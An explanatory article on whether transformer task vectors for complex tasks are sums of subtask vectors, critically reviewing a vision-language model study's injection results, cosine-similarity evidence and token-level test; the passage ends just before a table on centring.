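# Complex-task representations as sums of subtask components: token-level evidence in transformers

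## Token embeddings, task vectors and the claim that complex tasks are sums

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Many tasks combine simpler ones. To say whether a picture contains a large red object, for example, a model has to judge both size and colour. One hypothesis is that the model's vectors for the combined task are roughly the sum of its vectors for colour alone and for size alone. Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026), in *On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision-Language Models*, made this claim for models that take pictures as well as text, and wrote that complex-task representations "emerge as the superposition of atomic subtask components".

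An atomic subtask is a task that researchers treat as a basic part, such as judging colour alone. A complex task requires two or more atomic subtasks. If the vector for a complex task is the sum of its subtasks' vectors, models become much easier to study. For example, five attributes of an object give ten pairs and ten triples, and five vectors would account for all twenty combinations. This is a special case of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode concepts as directions in the space of their vectors.

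### How a token becomes a hidden state

A transformer starts from a table of learned vectors with one entry for each token in its vocabulary. As Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, the model takes the entry for a token, combines it with information about the token's position, and passes the result through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more. Each layer has two main components. The attention component brings in information from other tokens, and the feedforward component transforms each token's vector separately. Neither component overwrites the vector: each computes an output of the same length and adds it to what is already there. The vector at one token position after one layer is a hidden state. In the notation of Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, slightly simplified,

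h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + m(ℓ) + a₁(ℓ) + … + aₙ(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ, m(ℓ) is the output of the feedforward component, and a₁(ℓ) to aₙ(ℓ) are the outputs of the layer's n attention heads, which are separate copies of the attention mechanism with different weights.

Attention is essentially a weighted sum. For the token at position i, a head scores the relevance of every token up to and including i, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to sum vectors computed from the tokens. The same word therefore has different vectors in different texts. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a sentence about trees along the bank of a pond, "bank" starts from the same table entry as it would in a sentence about money, but attention then adds information from "pond". A contextual embedding is a token's hidden state, which depends on the surrounding text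 as well as on the token.

Suppose a prompt shows a picture followed by the text "red →", and the right answer is "yes" if the picture contains something red. A second prompt shows the same picture followed by "large red →". The token "red" has the same starting vector in both prompts, but in the second its hidden states can also carry information about "large". Because these models process text from left to right, the hidden states of "large" contain nothing from the "red" that follows it, although earlier examples in the prompt can still affect them.

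Since every layer adds its output, any hidden state is exactly the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of the layers so far. This is true of every transformer on every input, so it is not evidence that the state is a sum of subtasks. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated technical note, explains that if a researcher adds a vector v to a hidden state at one layer, all the later layers compute non-linear functions of the altered state. The resulting change in later hidden states is neither v nor any simple function of v. For the same reason, adding two vectors at once need not have the combined effect of adding each separately. Additive interventions often work fairly well in practice, but the note treats this as an empirical result that has to be shown for each method.

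### In-context learning and task vectors

In-context learning means performing a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) give the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model can complete with "Yellow". They suspected that the model compresses the examples into a single vector and then applies that vector to the query.

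To test this, they ran the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, "Plum →", and stored the hidden state of the last arrow at an intermediate layer. They then ran the model on a prompt with no examples, "Corn →", and replaced the arrow's hidden state at the same layer with the stored one. The dummy query kept information about corn out of the stored vector, and the short prompt left the later layers no examples to use. Across 18 tasks (among them translation, antonyms, and naming a country's capital) and seven language models, this kept around 80 to 90% of the accuracy that the models reached with the examples in the prompt. Without the examples or the stored vector, the models reached only 10 to 20%.

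A task vector is a hidden state taken from a prompt with examples of a task. Substituting it for a hidden state while the model runs on a prompt without examples makes the model do the task. Hendel and colleagues also tested what happens when the vector and the prompt conflict. They gave the model examples of turning verbs into the past tense but inserted the vector for turning verbs into gerunds, and the model produced the gerund 95% of the time. In two other pairs of conflicting tasks, the model followed the vector in 77% and 78% of cases.

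Todd and colleagues reached a similar result at about the same time. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) notes that they did so independently. They used injection, which adds a stored vector to a hidden state instead of replacing the state. They first tried averaging the last token's hidden states over many prompts for one task. When they added the average for the antonym task at layer 12 of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, the model gave correct antonyms 24.3% of the time with no examples in the prompt.

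"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" builds a task vector from the outputs of selected attention heads. To select them, it gives the model prompts with shuffled answers, replaces one head's output at a time with that head's average output on prompts with correct answers, and measures how much this raises the probability of the right answer. For GPT-J, the function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effect. Adding function vectors to the hidden states on prompts without examples raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, while adding plain averages of hidden states raised it only to 9.5%. The result therefore depends heavily on how the vector is extracted, and a weak result from raw hidden states does not show that the model has no usable representation of the task.

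Under the formal criterion in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), a model has formed a task vector if injecting or substituting it gives performance close to that with examples and better than that without. Ilharco and colleagues coined "task vector" for directions in the space of a model's weights, and Hendel and colleagues later applied the term to hidden states, which is the sense used here. Hendel and colleagues note that their tasks were simple ones with single-token answers, and that harder tasks may need more than one vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt, but describes how models form one as still poorly understood.

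### Cosine similarity

Much of the evidence for additivity consists of comparisons between vectors, and the usual measure is cosine similarity. For two vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' corresponding entries. The denominator is the product of their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The value runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (the same direction).

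The vectors u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) have a dot product of 12 + 12 = 24 and each has length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. The cosine similarity between (3, 4) and (6, 8) is exactly 1, although the second vector is twice as long. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a high score alone does not show that two vectors are nearly equal.

### The claim as a formula

For the running example, the claim is

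h(colour and size) = b + c + s + r

Here h is the hidden state in the complex task. The baseline b is the state in a comparable prompt that asks for neither colour nor size, and it holds everything that the prompts have in common, such as their format and the fact that a yes-or-no answer is due. The effect of the colour subtask, c, is the state in the colour prompt minus b, and the effect of the size subtask, s, is the state in the size prompt minus b. The remainder r is whatever is left over, which statisticians would call the interaction term:

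r = h(colour and size) − h(colour) − h(size) + b

Written this way, the formula always holds, because r absorbs any discrepancy. The hypothesis adds the claim that r is small relative to c and s, the two effects it is about. If b is very large, r can be negligible relative to the whole hidden state and still be as large as c and s.

The baseline also matters when researchers add task vectors. Let the baseline be b = (0, 0, 2), the colour component c = (2, 0, 0) and the size component s = (0, 1, 0). The colour state is (2, 0, 2), the size state is (0, 1, 2) and, with no remainder, the state for the complex task is (2, 1, 2). Adding the two single-task states gives (2, 1, 4), which counts the baseline twice, yet the cosine similarity between this sum and the true state is still about 0.95.

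Todd and colleagues avoided the double counting. One of their tasks was to take a list of countries and name the capital of the last one, so that a list from Italy to France gives "Paris". They built a vector for it from three simpler tasks:

v(last, capital) = v(last, copy) + v(first, capital) − v(first, copy)

If "copy the first item" is the baseline, this is exactly b + c + s, where one effect is the switch from copying a country to naming its capital and the other is the switch from the first item to the last. They report that such compositions work "to some extent", clearly succeeding on some tasks and failing on others. Shi and colleagues compose their vector more simply, by adding the task vectors of the atomic subtasks without subtracting anything.

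### Three readings of the claim

The statement that a complex-task representation "is a sum" can mean at least three things, and they differ a good deal in strength.

The claim that complex tasks are sums can mean that each part can be recovered from the whole. The hidden state for "large red" would then contain information about both colour and size, and a simple method could read out either. The usual method is a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries.

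Recovering each component with a linear probe is weak evidence that a representation is a sum of those components. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note on how neurons can encode coloured shapes, discusses a code with a separate neuron for every combination of colour and shape. A linear probe can detect "red" in such a code, although no neuron represents red alone. The same kind of code can represent colour and size, with neurons for large red, small red, large blue and small blue, in that order. A large red object is then (1, 0, 0, 0) and a small red one is (0, 1, 0, 0), so adding the first two entries detects red perfectly. An additive prediction for large red starts from small blue, (0, 0, 0, 1), and adds the effect of changing blue to red and the effect of changing small to large. The result is (0, 1, 1, −1), which has a cosine similarity of zero with the real vector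 for large red, so the additive prediction fails completely even though a linear probe can fully recover both colour and size.

(b) The sum of the parts approximates the whole vector. This requires the remainder r to be small at the layer and token position in question. Evidence for this reading has to compare the sum with the vector from the complex task. Showing that a token has similar embeddings in a simple and a complex prompt is not enough, because that comparison involves no addition. Even a very good approximation does not show that the model uses the sum, since later layers might depend on the small part that the sum leaves out.

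(c) The model's behaviour depends on that sum. To test this, researchers have to inject or substitute the sum, or remove one of its parts, and observe what the model then does. If injecting the composed vector for colour and size makes a model judge both attributes correctly in a prompt without examples, the later layers can evidently use such a sum. This does not quite show that the model forms the same sum itself when it reads a normal prompt for the complex task. Showing that also requires either a good match between the vectors or a test in which removing the colour component from a naturally occurring state disturbs only the colour judgement.

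A result on additivity should be judged by which of these readings it supports. Probes support (a), and direct comparisons of vectors can support (b). Only interventions provide evidence about (c), which would have to be true for someone to control a model by adding and subtracting subtasks.

### Three uses of "superposition"

The word "superposition" makes this literature harder to read than it should be, because researchers use it for three different things.

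Shi and colleagues use "superposition" to mean a sum of components, as when two waves superpose in physics. A vector is an additive superposition in this sense if it is approximately the sum of component vectors.

Most research on the internals of neural networks instead uses "superposition" to mean feature superposition, in which a network stores more feature directions than the space has dimensions, so the directions overlap. Olah contrasts this with composition, in which independent features such as a colour and a shape combine to represent one object. Shi and colleagues describe something closer to Olah's composition than to his superposition. Olah argues that the two compete for the same capacity. Four on-or-off neurons can hold four independent features in any combination, or distinguish up to sixteen unrelated items if only one occurs at a time. Networks can mix the two strategies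 when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. A model could therefore show both additive and feature superposition, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

The third use concerns outputs. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, gave models prompts that mixed examples of several tasks, and found that the models spread their output probabilities over the answers to more than one of them. They call this task superposition and describe it, as a deliberate simplification, with the formula

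P(output | prompt) ≈ Σ P(output | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

where the sum runs over the possible tasks. In one case the prompt mixed additions with answers in digits, English, French and Spanish, and ended with "91 + 83 →". Llama-3 70B gave one form of the correct answer a probability of about 0.52 and the other three between 0.11 and 0.22 each. Xiong and colleagues themselves separate this from feature superposition, which is a matter of internal vectors.

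Task superposition also differs from performing a complex task. If a prompt mixes examples of naming an object's colour with examples of naming its size, a model that shows task superposition divides its probability between "red" and "large", and either answer is correct. The complex task has one correct answer, which the model cannot find reliably without evaluating both attributes.

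## The direct test: adding subtask vectors in vision-language models

A vision-language model is a language model with a visual encoder, which turns a picture into vectors that the language model processes along with the text. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, had already found that such models form task vectors. They extracted a vector from five text examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and substituted it for a hidden state while the model processed a picture with no examples. This raised Idefics2's average accuracy on six tasks from 0.01 to 0.51.

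In a study published at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026, Shi and colleagues tested whether adding such vectors produces a vector for a more complex task. They thought this might fail because the model's vectors for pictures and text may not be perfectly aligned, or because interactions between the two could disrupt the addition.

### Prompts, vectors and tasks

The experiment uses three kinds of prompt. A few-shot prompt has several examples followed by a real query, and it measures how well the model does the task from examples. An extraction prompt has the same examples followed by a fixed dummy query. An injection prompt has a real query and no examples. The queries that Shi and colleagues print are yes-or-no, like "red →" above. The query "cube →" tests shape alone, and "red cube →" tests colour and shape together.

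To obtain a task vector, they ran the model on an extraction prompt and stored the hidden state of the last text token at layer ℓ:

θ(ℓ) = h_extraction(ℓ)

They then ran the model on an injection prompt and added the stored vector at the same layer:

h̃(ℓ) = h_query(ℓ) + θ(ℓ)

Hendel and colleagues had replaced the hidden state in their text-only experiments, whereas here the model keeps its own state and the vector comes on top. For a complex task, the composed vector is simply the sum of the subtask vectors:

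θ_composed(ℓ) = θ_colour(ℓ) + θ_size(ℓ)

Shi and colleagues compared the accuracy this vector produces with the accuracy from a direct vector, which they extracted from examples of the complex task. As a baseline, they injected a random sum, the sum of two subtask vectors picked at random from the pool of attributes.

The fixed dummy query ensures that differences between task vectors do not come from different queries. However, each vector probably encodes the model's answer to the dummy query as well as the task, because it comes from the hidden state of the last token, where the model predicts its next word. If that answer is "no", injecting the vector could push the model towards "no" on every item.

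Shi and colleagues used images from two datasets. CLEVR contains computer-generated scenes of simple objects, for which they defined five atomic subtasks (shape, colour, material, size and position), giving ten pairs. GQA contains photographs, for which they used shape, colour and material, giving three pairs. They tested IDEFICS-8B (probably the same model as Idefics2), LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct on 200 items per task and averaged each result over three random seeds. The models chose the most probable token at each step and generated at most two tokens.

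For each task, Shi and colleagues report results at the layer where injection worked best, which was layer 17 or 20 in IDEFICS-8B. They mention no separate validation set like the one Luo and colleagues used to choose their layer, so these scores may be slightly too high.

### Results in IDEFICS-8B

For single subtasks, Shi and colleagues found that injecting the task vector gave about the same accuracy as putting three examples in the prompt. The table shows some of their results for complex tasks. For the tasks with three attributes, they give no standard deviations and do not name the model, which is presumably also IDEFICS-8B.

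| Complex task | Three examples in the prompt | Direct vector | Composed vector | Random sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-material (CLEVR) | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Colour-size (CLEVR) | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Shape-colour (CLEVR) | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Size-position (CLEVR) | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Size-material (CLEVR) | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Shape-colour (GQA) | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
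| Colour-material (GQA) | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Colour-size-material | – | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Shape-colour-size | – | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Shape-material-position | – | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Shape-colour-position | – | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

Over all ten CLEVR pairs, accuracy averages about 0.69 with the direct vector, 0.67 with the composed vector and 0.39 with the random sum. The composed vector beats the random sum on every pair, and it beats the direct vector on five pairs and loses on five. On GQA, it is slightly ahead of the direct vector on all three pairs. In this model, adding two subtask vectors works about as well as extracting a vector for the complex task.

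Comparisons within a single pair are much less reliable, because some results vary widely between seeds. The composed vector for shape-colour scores 0.76 with a standard deviation of 0.34, and the direct vector for shape-position scores 0.69 with a standard deviation of 0.39. Colour-material on CLEVR is an exception, with standard deviations of 0.04 for the direct vector and 0.01 for the composed one, so the composed vector's lead of 0.18 on that pair is probably real. That lead also counts slightly against the claim that the composed vector approximates the direct one, since a close approximation should perform about as well as the original.

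With three attributes, the composed vector does well when all of them describe the object itself. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that additive composition scales beyond pairs. On shape-colour-position the composed vector falls well short of the direct vector (0.52 against 0.77), though on shape-material-position it is slightly ahead. The random sums also do better here than on most pairs, reaching 0.58 on colour-size-material. This is not surprising if each random sum contains three different subtask vectors, because three attributes drawn at random from the five always include at least one of the task's own three, and include two or more 70% of the time.

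### Which attention heads the vectors affect

If the composed and direct vectors work in the same way, they should depend on the same parts of the model. To test this, Shi and colleagues set the output of one attention head at a time to zero and measured how much the model's logits changed. Logits are the scores for every possible next token before they are converted into probabilities. They then ranked the heads by how much the size of this change differed with and without injection. Seven of the ten highest-ranked heads for the composed vector were also in the top ten for the direct vector.

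Models of this size have around a thousand attention heads, so two random sets of ten would share almost none. Shi and colleagues do not report the overlap between the direct vector and a random sum, which would be a more informative comparison. All their tasks have the same prompt format, and some heads may matter because they handle the arrow or produce the words "yes" and "no". The measure does not distinguish these from heads that deal with colour or size, because it counts any change in the logits, even if it doesn't affect the right answer.

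Later work suggests that this is a practical problem. Li and Li (2026), in *Uncovering Separable and Composable Skill Mechanisms in Vision-Language Models*, looked for the heads behind four skills: counting, judging position, comparing sizes and comparing distances. They scored a set of heads by its effect on the intended skill minus its largest effect on any other skill. In Qwen2.5-VL, heads selected using written-out answers such as "4 people" scored 40.06 points when tested on such answers, but only 6.67 when the model had to answer with a letter. The twenty highest-ranked heads for each skill scored −4.69 on average, so they typically affected some other skill more than the intended one. Two vectors that carry different subtasks could therefore have much the same ten most influential heads.

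Li and Li also tested whether the heads for two skills complement each other in tasks that need both. They disrupted both sets of heads together and compared the damage with that from disrupting one set plus an equal number of random heads. For position and size in Qwen2.5-VL, disrupting both sets changed 12.82 percentage points more answers from right to wrong than the comparison did. For distance and size, the difference was −2.12 points, so the second skill's heads mattered no more than random ones. This is some evidence that vision-language models can combine separate mechanisms, at least for certain pairs of skills, but it does not show that they do so by adding vectors.

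### The token-level test

Shi and colleagues also wanted to explain why addition works. They expected the sum to appear in the contextual embeddings of individual tokens too.

They tested it on one task pair, colour-size, in one model, IDEFICS-8B. They took tokens that occur with the same meaning in atomic and complex prompts and computed the cosine similarity between each token's embeddings in the two prompts. Their example is "cube" in "cube →" and "red cube →". They averaged the similarities over many examples, separately for nine tokens: six colours (blue, brown, gray, green, red and yellow), "large", "small" and "sphere". As a baseline, they compared mismatched tokens, such as "brown" in a colour prompt and a different word in the corresponding complex prompt. Cosine similarities were near 0.9 for matched tokens and around 0.3 for mismatched ones.

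From this, Shi and colleagues infer that complex tasks "are encoded as superpositions of atomic components" and that each subtask contributes its own independent subspace, meaning a separate set of directions. In the abstract, they write that additive composition "arises because" complex-task representations are superpositions of subtask components, but in their list of contributions they make the weaker claim that the token result is "consistent with" additive compositionality.

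The test involves no addition, and it examines different hidden states from the injection experiments. The task vectors come from the last token of the prompt, while "red" and "large" appear earlier. Even if the embedding of "red" were almost identical in the two prompts, the last token's state could still combine colour and size in some way other than addition.

On CLEVR, injecting composed vectors fails in both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, but Shi and colleagues did not report the token test for either model. If matched tokens also reached 0.9 in these models, the token result could not explain why addition works in IDEFICS-8B.

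### The appendix: two models in which addition fails on CLEVR

Shi and colleagues state in the abstract, without qualification, that the sum of the subtask vectors approximates the complex task's vector. The appendix gives results for the other two models on five of the ten CLEVR pairs, and no composed vector there scores above 0.27.

| CLEVR pair | LLaVA-1.5: direct vector | LLaVA-1.5: composed vector | Qwen2-VL: direct vector | Qwen2-VL: composed vector |
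|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-material | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Colour-size | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Shape-colour | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Shape-position | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Size-position | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

In the main text, Shi and colleagues say that the approximation is strongest in IDEFICS-8B, "moderate but stable" in Qwen2-VL and weakest in LLaVA-1.5, and that these differences closely mirror how well the models do the tasks from prompts. That explanation does not fit Qwen2-VL. The model reaches 0.79 with three examples of size-position in the prompt and 0.90 with the direct vector, so it can evidently do the task, and a single injected vector is enough to make it do so. Yet the sum of the vectors for size and position yields only 0.25.

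In the main text, Qwen2-VL's accuracy on shape-colour is 0.73 with the direct vector and 0.50 with the composed one. These figures come from an additional experiment with two examples per prompt. With three examples, as in the main experiments, the accuracies are 0.35 and 0.18. It is odd for a third example to more than halve the accuracy of both vectors, and Shi and colleagues do not comment on it.

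LLaVA-1.5's results are less clear. On three of the five pairs, even the direct vector fails, so there is little for a composed vector to match. The colour-material score is 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.19, which three runs with accuracies of 0, 0 and 0.33 would give, so the vector may have done nothing in some runs. The direct vector's high scores on the two pairs with position may not reflect real success either. Both have a standard deviation of 0.00, which a model that gave the same answer to every item would also produce, since the test items were the same for every seed. If 95% of the size-position items had the answer "no", always answering "no" would score 0.95. Luo and colleagues also describe LLaVA as unable to learn from examples that contain images, and left that condition out of their own tests.

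It would help to know how many items had each answer, but Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026) marked the question about dataset statistics and splits as not applicable in *Responsible NLP Checklist*, the reporting form that accompanies their study. Qwen2-VL therefore provides the firmer evidence of failure, because its direct vectors work on several pairs and their scores vary between seeds.

Adding subtask vectors works much better on GQA. With three examples per extraction prompt, the composed vectors score between 0.61 and 0.69 in LLaVA-1.5 and between 0.58 and 0.62 in Qwen2-VL, always within 0.04 of the direct vectors. This shows that neither model's architecture rules out additive composition.

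However, the results for LLaVA-1.5 on GQA should be treated with some caution. On shape-colour, its direct vector scores 0.01 with two examples and 0.65 with three, and its composed vector scores 0.24 and 0.69, which are large increases for one more example. With three examples, LLaVA-1.5 also scores within 0.02 of IDEFICS-8B on every GQA pair, for both kinds of vector, although the two models' scores are far apart with two examples. Shi and colleagues do not explain this.

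### High cosine similarity, low accuracy

Shi and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the direct and composed vectors at layers 17 to 24. The direct vector was more similar to the composed vector than to a random sum, which they take as confirmation of additivity. The next table lists these similarities with the accuracies. The accuracies are averages of the published scores for individual pairs, and on CLEVR they cover the five pairs for which all three models have results.

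| Model and dataset | Accuracy: direct vector | Accuracy: composed vector | Cosine: direct and composed | Cosine: direct and random sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS-8B, CLEVR | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.74–0.83 | 0.62–0.71 |
| LLaVA-1.5, CLEVR | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.86–0.90 | 0.78–0.82 |
| Qwen2-VL, CLEVR | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.85–0.90 | 0.76–0.80 |
| IDEFICS-8B, GQA | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.83–0.85 | 0.69–0.73 |
| LLaVA-1.5, GQA | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.88–0.90 | 0.74–0.78 |
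| Qwen2-VL, GQA | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.89–0.91 | 0.74–0.80 |

On CLEVR, the model in which addition works, IDEFICS-8B, has the lowest cosine similarities between composed and direct vectors. At layer 17, the similarity is 0.74 in IDEFICS-8B and 0.86 in LLaVA-1.5. Even random sums in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL have similarities of 0.76 to 0.82 to the direct vectors, about the same as the successful composed vectors in IDEFICS-8B. A high cosine similarity between two task vectors is therefore not a reliable sign that they have the same effect when injected.

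This is partly because each vector is a complete hidden state, so it includes the baseline b, which is similar for every task. Luo and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.58 between task vectors for different tasks, although their tasks were as different as naming a capital and naming the flavour of a food. The subtasks of Shi and colleagues are much more alike, so their vectors should have higher similarities.

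A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.86 to the direct vector still has a perpendicular component about half its own length, because √(1 − 0.86²) ≈ 0.51. If the information that separates "yes" from "no" lies in the perpendicular directions, the two vectors can have quite different effects.

The composed vector is more similar to the direct vector than the random sum is, and the size of this margin fits the accuracies better than the similarity itself does. Averaged over the eight layers, the margin is between 0.11 and 0.13 in the four cases where addition works, and 0.08 (LLaVA-1.5 on CLEVR) and 0.09 (Qwen2-VL on CLEVR) in the two where it fails. With six cases and such small differences, this could easily be a coincidence, but a real relationship would make sense because subtracting the random sum's similarity removes some of what all the vectors share.

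Vector length may also matter. Cosine similarity ignores it, but injection adds each vector at its full length. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a sum of length 1.9, so a composed vector can change the hidden state almost twice as much as a direct one. The composed vector also counts the baseline b twice. One model might still work, or even perform better, with the larger change, while another produces nonsense. That would fit the composed vector's lead on colour-material in IDEFICS-8B and its failures on CLEVR in the other two models, but not their good results on GQA. Injecting half of the sum would be an easy test, but Shi and colleagues report only plain addition.

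An independent study combined vectors in a way that avoids the problem. Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, built vectors for the relations above, below, left of and right of. They then tested the models on diagonal relations such as "above left", for which they had built no vector. For each problem they used one worked example, a picture in which object y stands in the unknown relation to object x. They injected each basic vector v(t) in turn, measured the probability that the model then gave to y, and used these probabilities as weights:

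w(t) = P(y | x, v(t)) / Σ P(y | x, v(t′))

v(combined) = Σ w(t) v(t)

Because the weights add up to one, the result is an average, so whatever the four vectors share is counted only once. Injecting it while the model processed a new picture gave 45.1% accuracy in Qwen3-VL, compared with 28.7% for the model with four examples in the prompt. In OpenFlamingo the figures were 16.8% and 8.1%. Linear combination can therefore work in a Qwen model, although this test used a different model from that family, different tasks, and vectors made from selected attention heads. Fu and colleagues compared the combined vector only with prompting. A comparison with the best single vector would have shown how much the combination adds, since the vector for "above" alone already supplies part of "above left".

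### How much could come from the answer format?

Without examples or an injected vector, the models mostly score zero on shape-material and shape-colour in both datasets. Shi and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.00 in ten of the twelve combinations of model, dataset and task, and 0.18 and 0.21 in the other two, both for IDEFICS-8B on shape-colour. If the answers are split about equally between yes and no, guessing would score about 0.5. A score of zero means that the model does not answer yes or no at all. It might describe the picture or continue the phrase instead.

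An injected vector can thus raise accuracy considerably just by making the model answer in the right format. Because a query such as "red cube →" already names the attributes, the model needs only the instruction to say whether the phrase fits the picture. A vector that carried this instruction and no information about colour or shape could, in principle, be enough for every task in the study.

A large gain from injecting a vector does not show that the vector itself contains the skill. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, models without task information scored 0.00 or 0.01 on average, while always giving the most common answer from the examples would have scored 0.14. In *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026) trained two vectors per task, one for the end of the prompt, where the model starts its answer, and one for most of the other tokens. Adding them to the input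 embeddings raised the accuracy of LLaVA-Interleave-7B on a standard set of questions about pictures from 27.65% to 76.07%, compared with 68.61% for eight examples in the prompt. They concluded that the first vector sets a shared answer format, the second adds evidence from the query, and together they mainly elicit answers that the model already holds.

The random sums partly answer this. All the subtasks have the same format, so a random sum should convey it about as well as the composed vector does. The two vectors also have about the same length and contain the baseline the same number of times. If only format mattered, they would score about the same. In IDEFICS-8B, however, the composed vector scores higher by an average of 0.28 over the ten CLEVR pairs and by 0.27 to 0.48 on GQA. The choice of subtask vectors clearly matters, at least in that model.

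The effect of the random sums on the output is less clear. On colour-material they score 0.22 on CLEVR and 0.21 on GQA, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing on balanced yes-or-no questions. Either the answers are far from balanced, or the model often fails to answer yes or no even with a random sum. If the model often fails to answer yes or no, the random sum has not conveyed the format, and comparing it with the composed vector does not separate the effect of the format from that of the subtasks. Counting the correct answers, the wrong answers in the right format, and all other outputs would show which explanation is right.

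The random sums often contain a correct subtask as well. There are only three GQA attributes to choose from, so any two include at least one of the two that a task requires. A random sum for shape-colour might combine the vectors for colour and material, and its score could be low because the shape vector is missing or because the material vector lowers the score. Injecting the colour vector alone would distinguish these explanations. It would also show whether the second vector in a successful sum contributes anything, which is essential to the claim, but Shi and colleagues do not report results for single subtask vectors on complex tasks.

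For LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, they report how similar the random sums are to the direct vectors, but not how accurate the models are after a random sum is injected. In those models, the composed vectors score 0.14 to 0.27 on CLEVR, no better than random sums score in IDEFICS-8B. These scores are also below what guessing would give on balanced questions, so in these cases the composed vector may not even convey the answer format.

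## What similarity between token embeddings can show

In the token-level test by Shi and colleagues, the same token had a cosine similarity near 0.9 between an atomic and a complex prompt, while mismatched tokens had one around 0.3. Both figures can arise when the two prompts share no task component and also when the complex state is an exact sum of subtask components, so they are not evidence for or against the claim.

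### Two ways to obtain 0.9 and 0.3

Suppose every hidden state is the sum of three perpendicular parts. The first is the same for all tokens and has squared length 3. The second depends only on the token's identity, such as "red", and has squared length 6. The third depends on the task context and has squared length 1. The squared lengths of perpendicular parts add up, so every state has squared length 10.

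If "red" appears in two prompts with unrelated tasks, its two states share the common part and the identity part, but their context parts are perpendicular. Their dot product is 3 + 6 = 9, and their cosine similarity is 9/10 = 0.9. Two different tokens in unrelated contexts share only the common part, so their cosine similarity is 3/10 = 0.3.

Now suppose instead that the complex state is an exact sum. The common part has a squared length of 1.2, the identity part 7.8, and the colour effect c 2.8. The colour-size prompt adds a perpendicular size effect s, also with a squared length of 2.8, and there is no remainder. The state of "red" then has a squared length of 11.8 in the colour prompt and 14.6 in the colour-size prompt, and

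cos = 11.8 / √(11.8 × 14.6) ≈ 0.90

A different token in the colour-size prompt shares the common part and the colour effect with "red" in the colour prompt. Their dot product is 1.2 + 2.8 = 4, so their cosine similarity is about 0.30.

The mismatched pairs are a poor baseline because they change the word as well as the prompt. Most of the gap between 0.3 and 0.9 could arise because "red" is the same word in both prompts and so has the same starting vector. Shi and colleagues do not say at which layer they compared the tokens, so it is hard to judge how much the shared starting vector contributes to the similarity of 0.9.

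### Why unrelated tokens have similar embeddings

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, but hidden states tend to point in similar directions. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the cosine similarity between randomly chosen words in three early language models. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Embeddings that cluster around one direction are called anisotropic.

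Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average similarity of random words from the average similarity of the same word in different contexts. A similarity of 0.95 across contexts is evidence that context hardly affects a word only if random words are much less similar. If random words have a similarity of 0.99, the word's occurrences are less alike than two random words. The same subtraction turns the result of Shi and colleagues into 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Subtracting removes the common part but not the contribution of the word's identity, which accounts for the entire 0.6 in the first of the two models above.

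Later work traced much of the common part to a few dimensions. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the cosine similarity into one term per dimension, uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), and averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In two layers of the model XLNet, a single dimension contributed over 99% of the average similarity. In XLNet's last layer, the dominant dimension had a mean value of 180, while the other dimensions had a mean of about −0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.77.

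Such dimensions can also determine which pairs look similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one dimension from layer 11 of BERT, similarities computed from the remaining dimensions explained only 4.6% of the variance in the original ones. They then set individual dimensions to zero and found that those that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that affected the models' predictions most. A high similarity between two of a model's embeddings can therefore depend mostly on values that barely affect its predictions.

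### What centring changes

Centring means subtracting an average vector before computing similarities. Subtracting the average over all tokens removes the component they share, while subtracting a token's own average state also removes the component that identifies that token. The table shows the results of both methods for the two models above.

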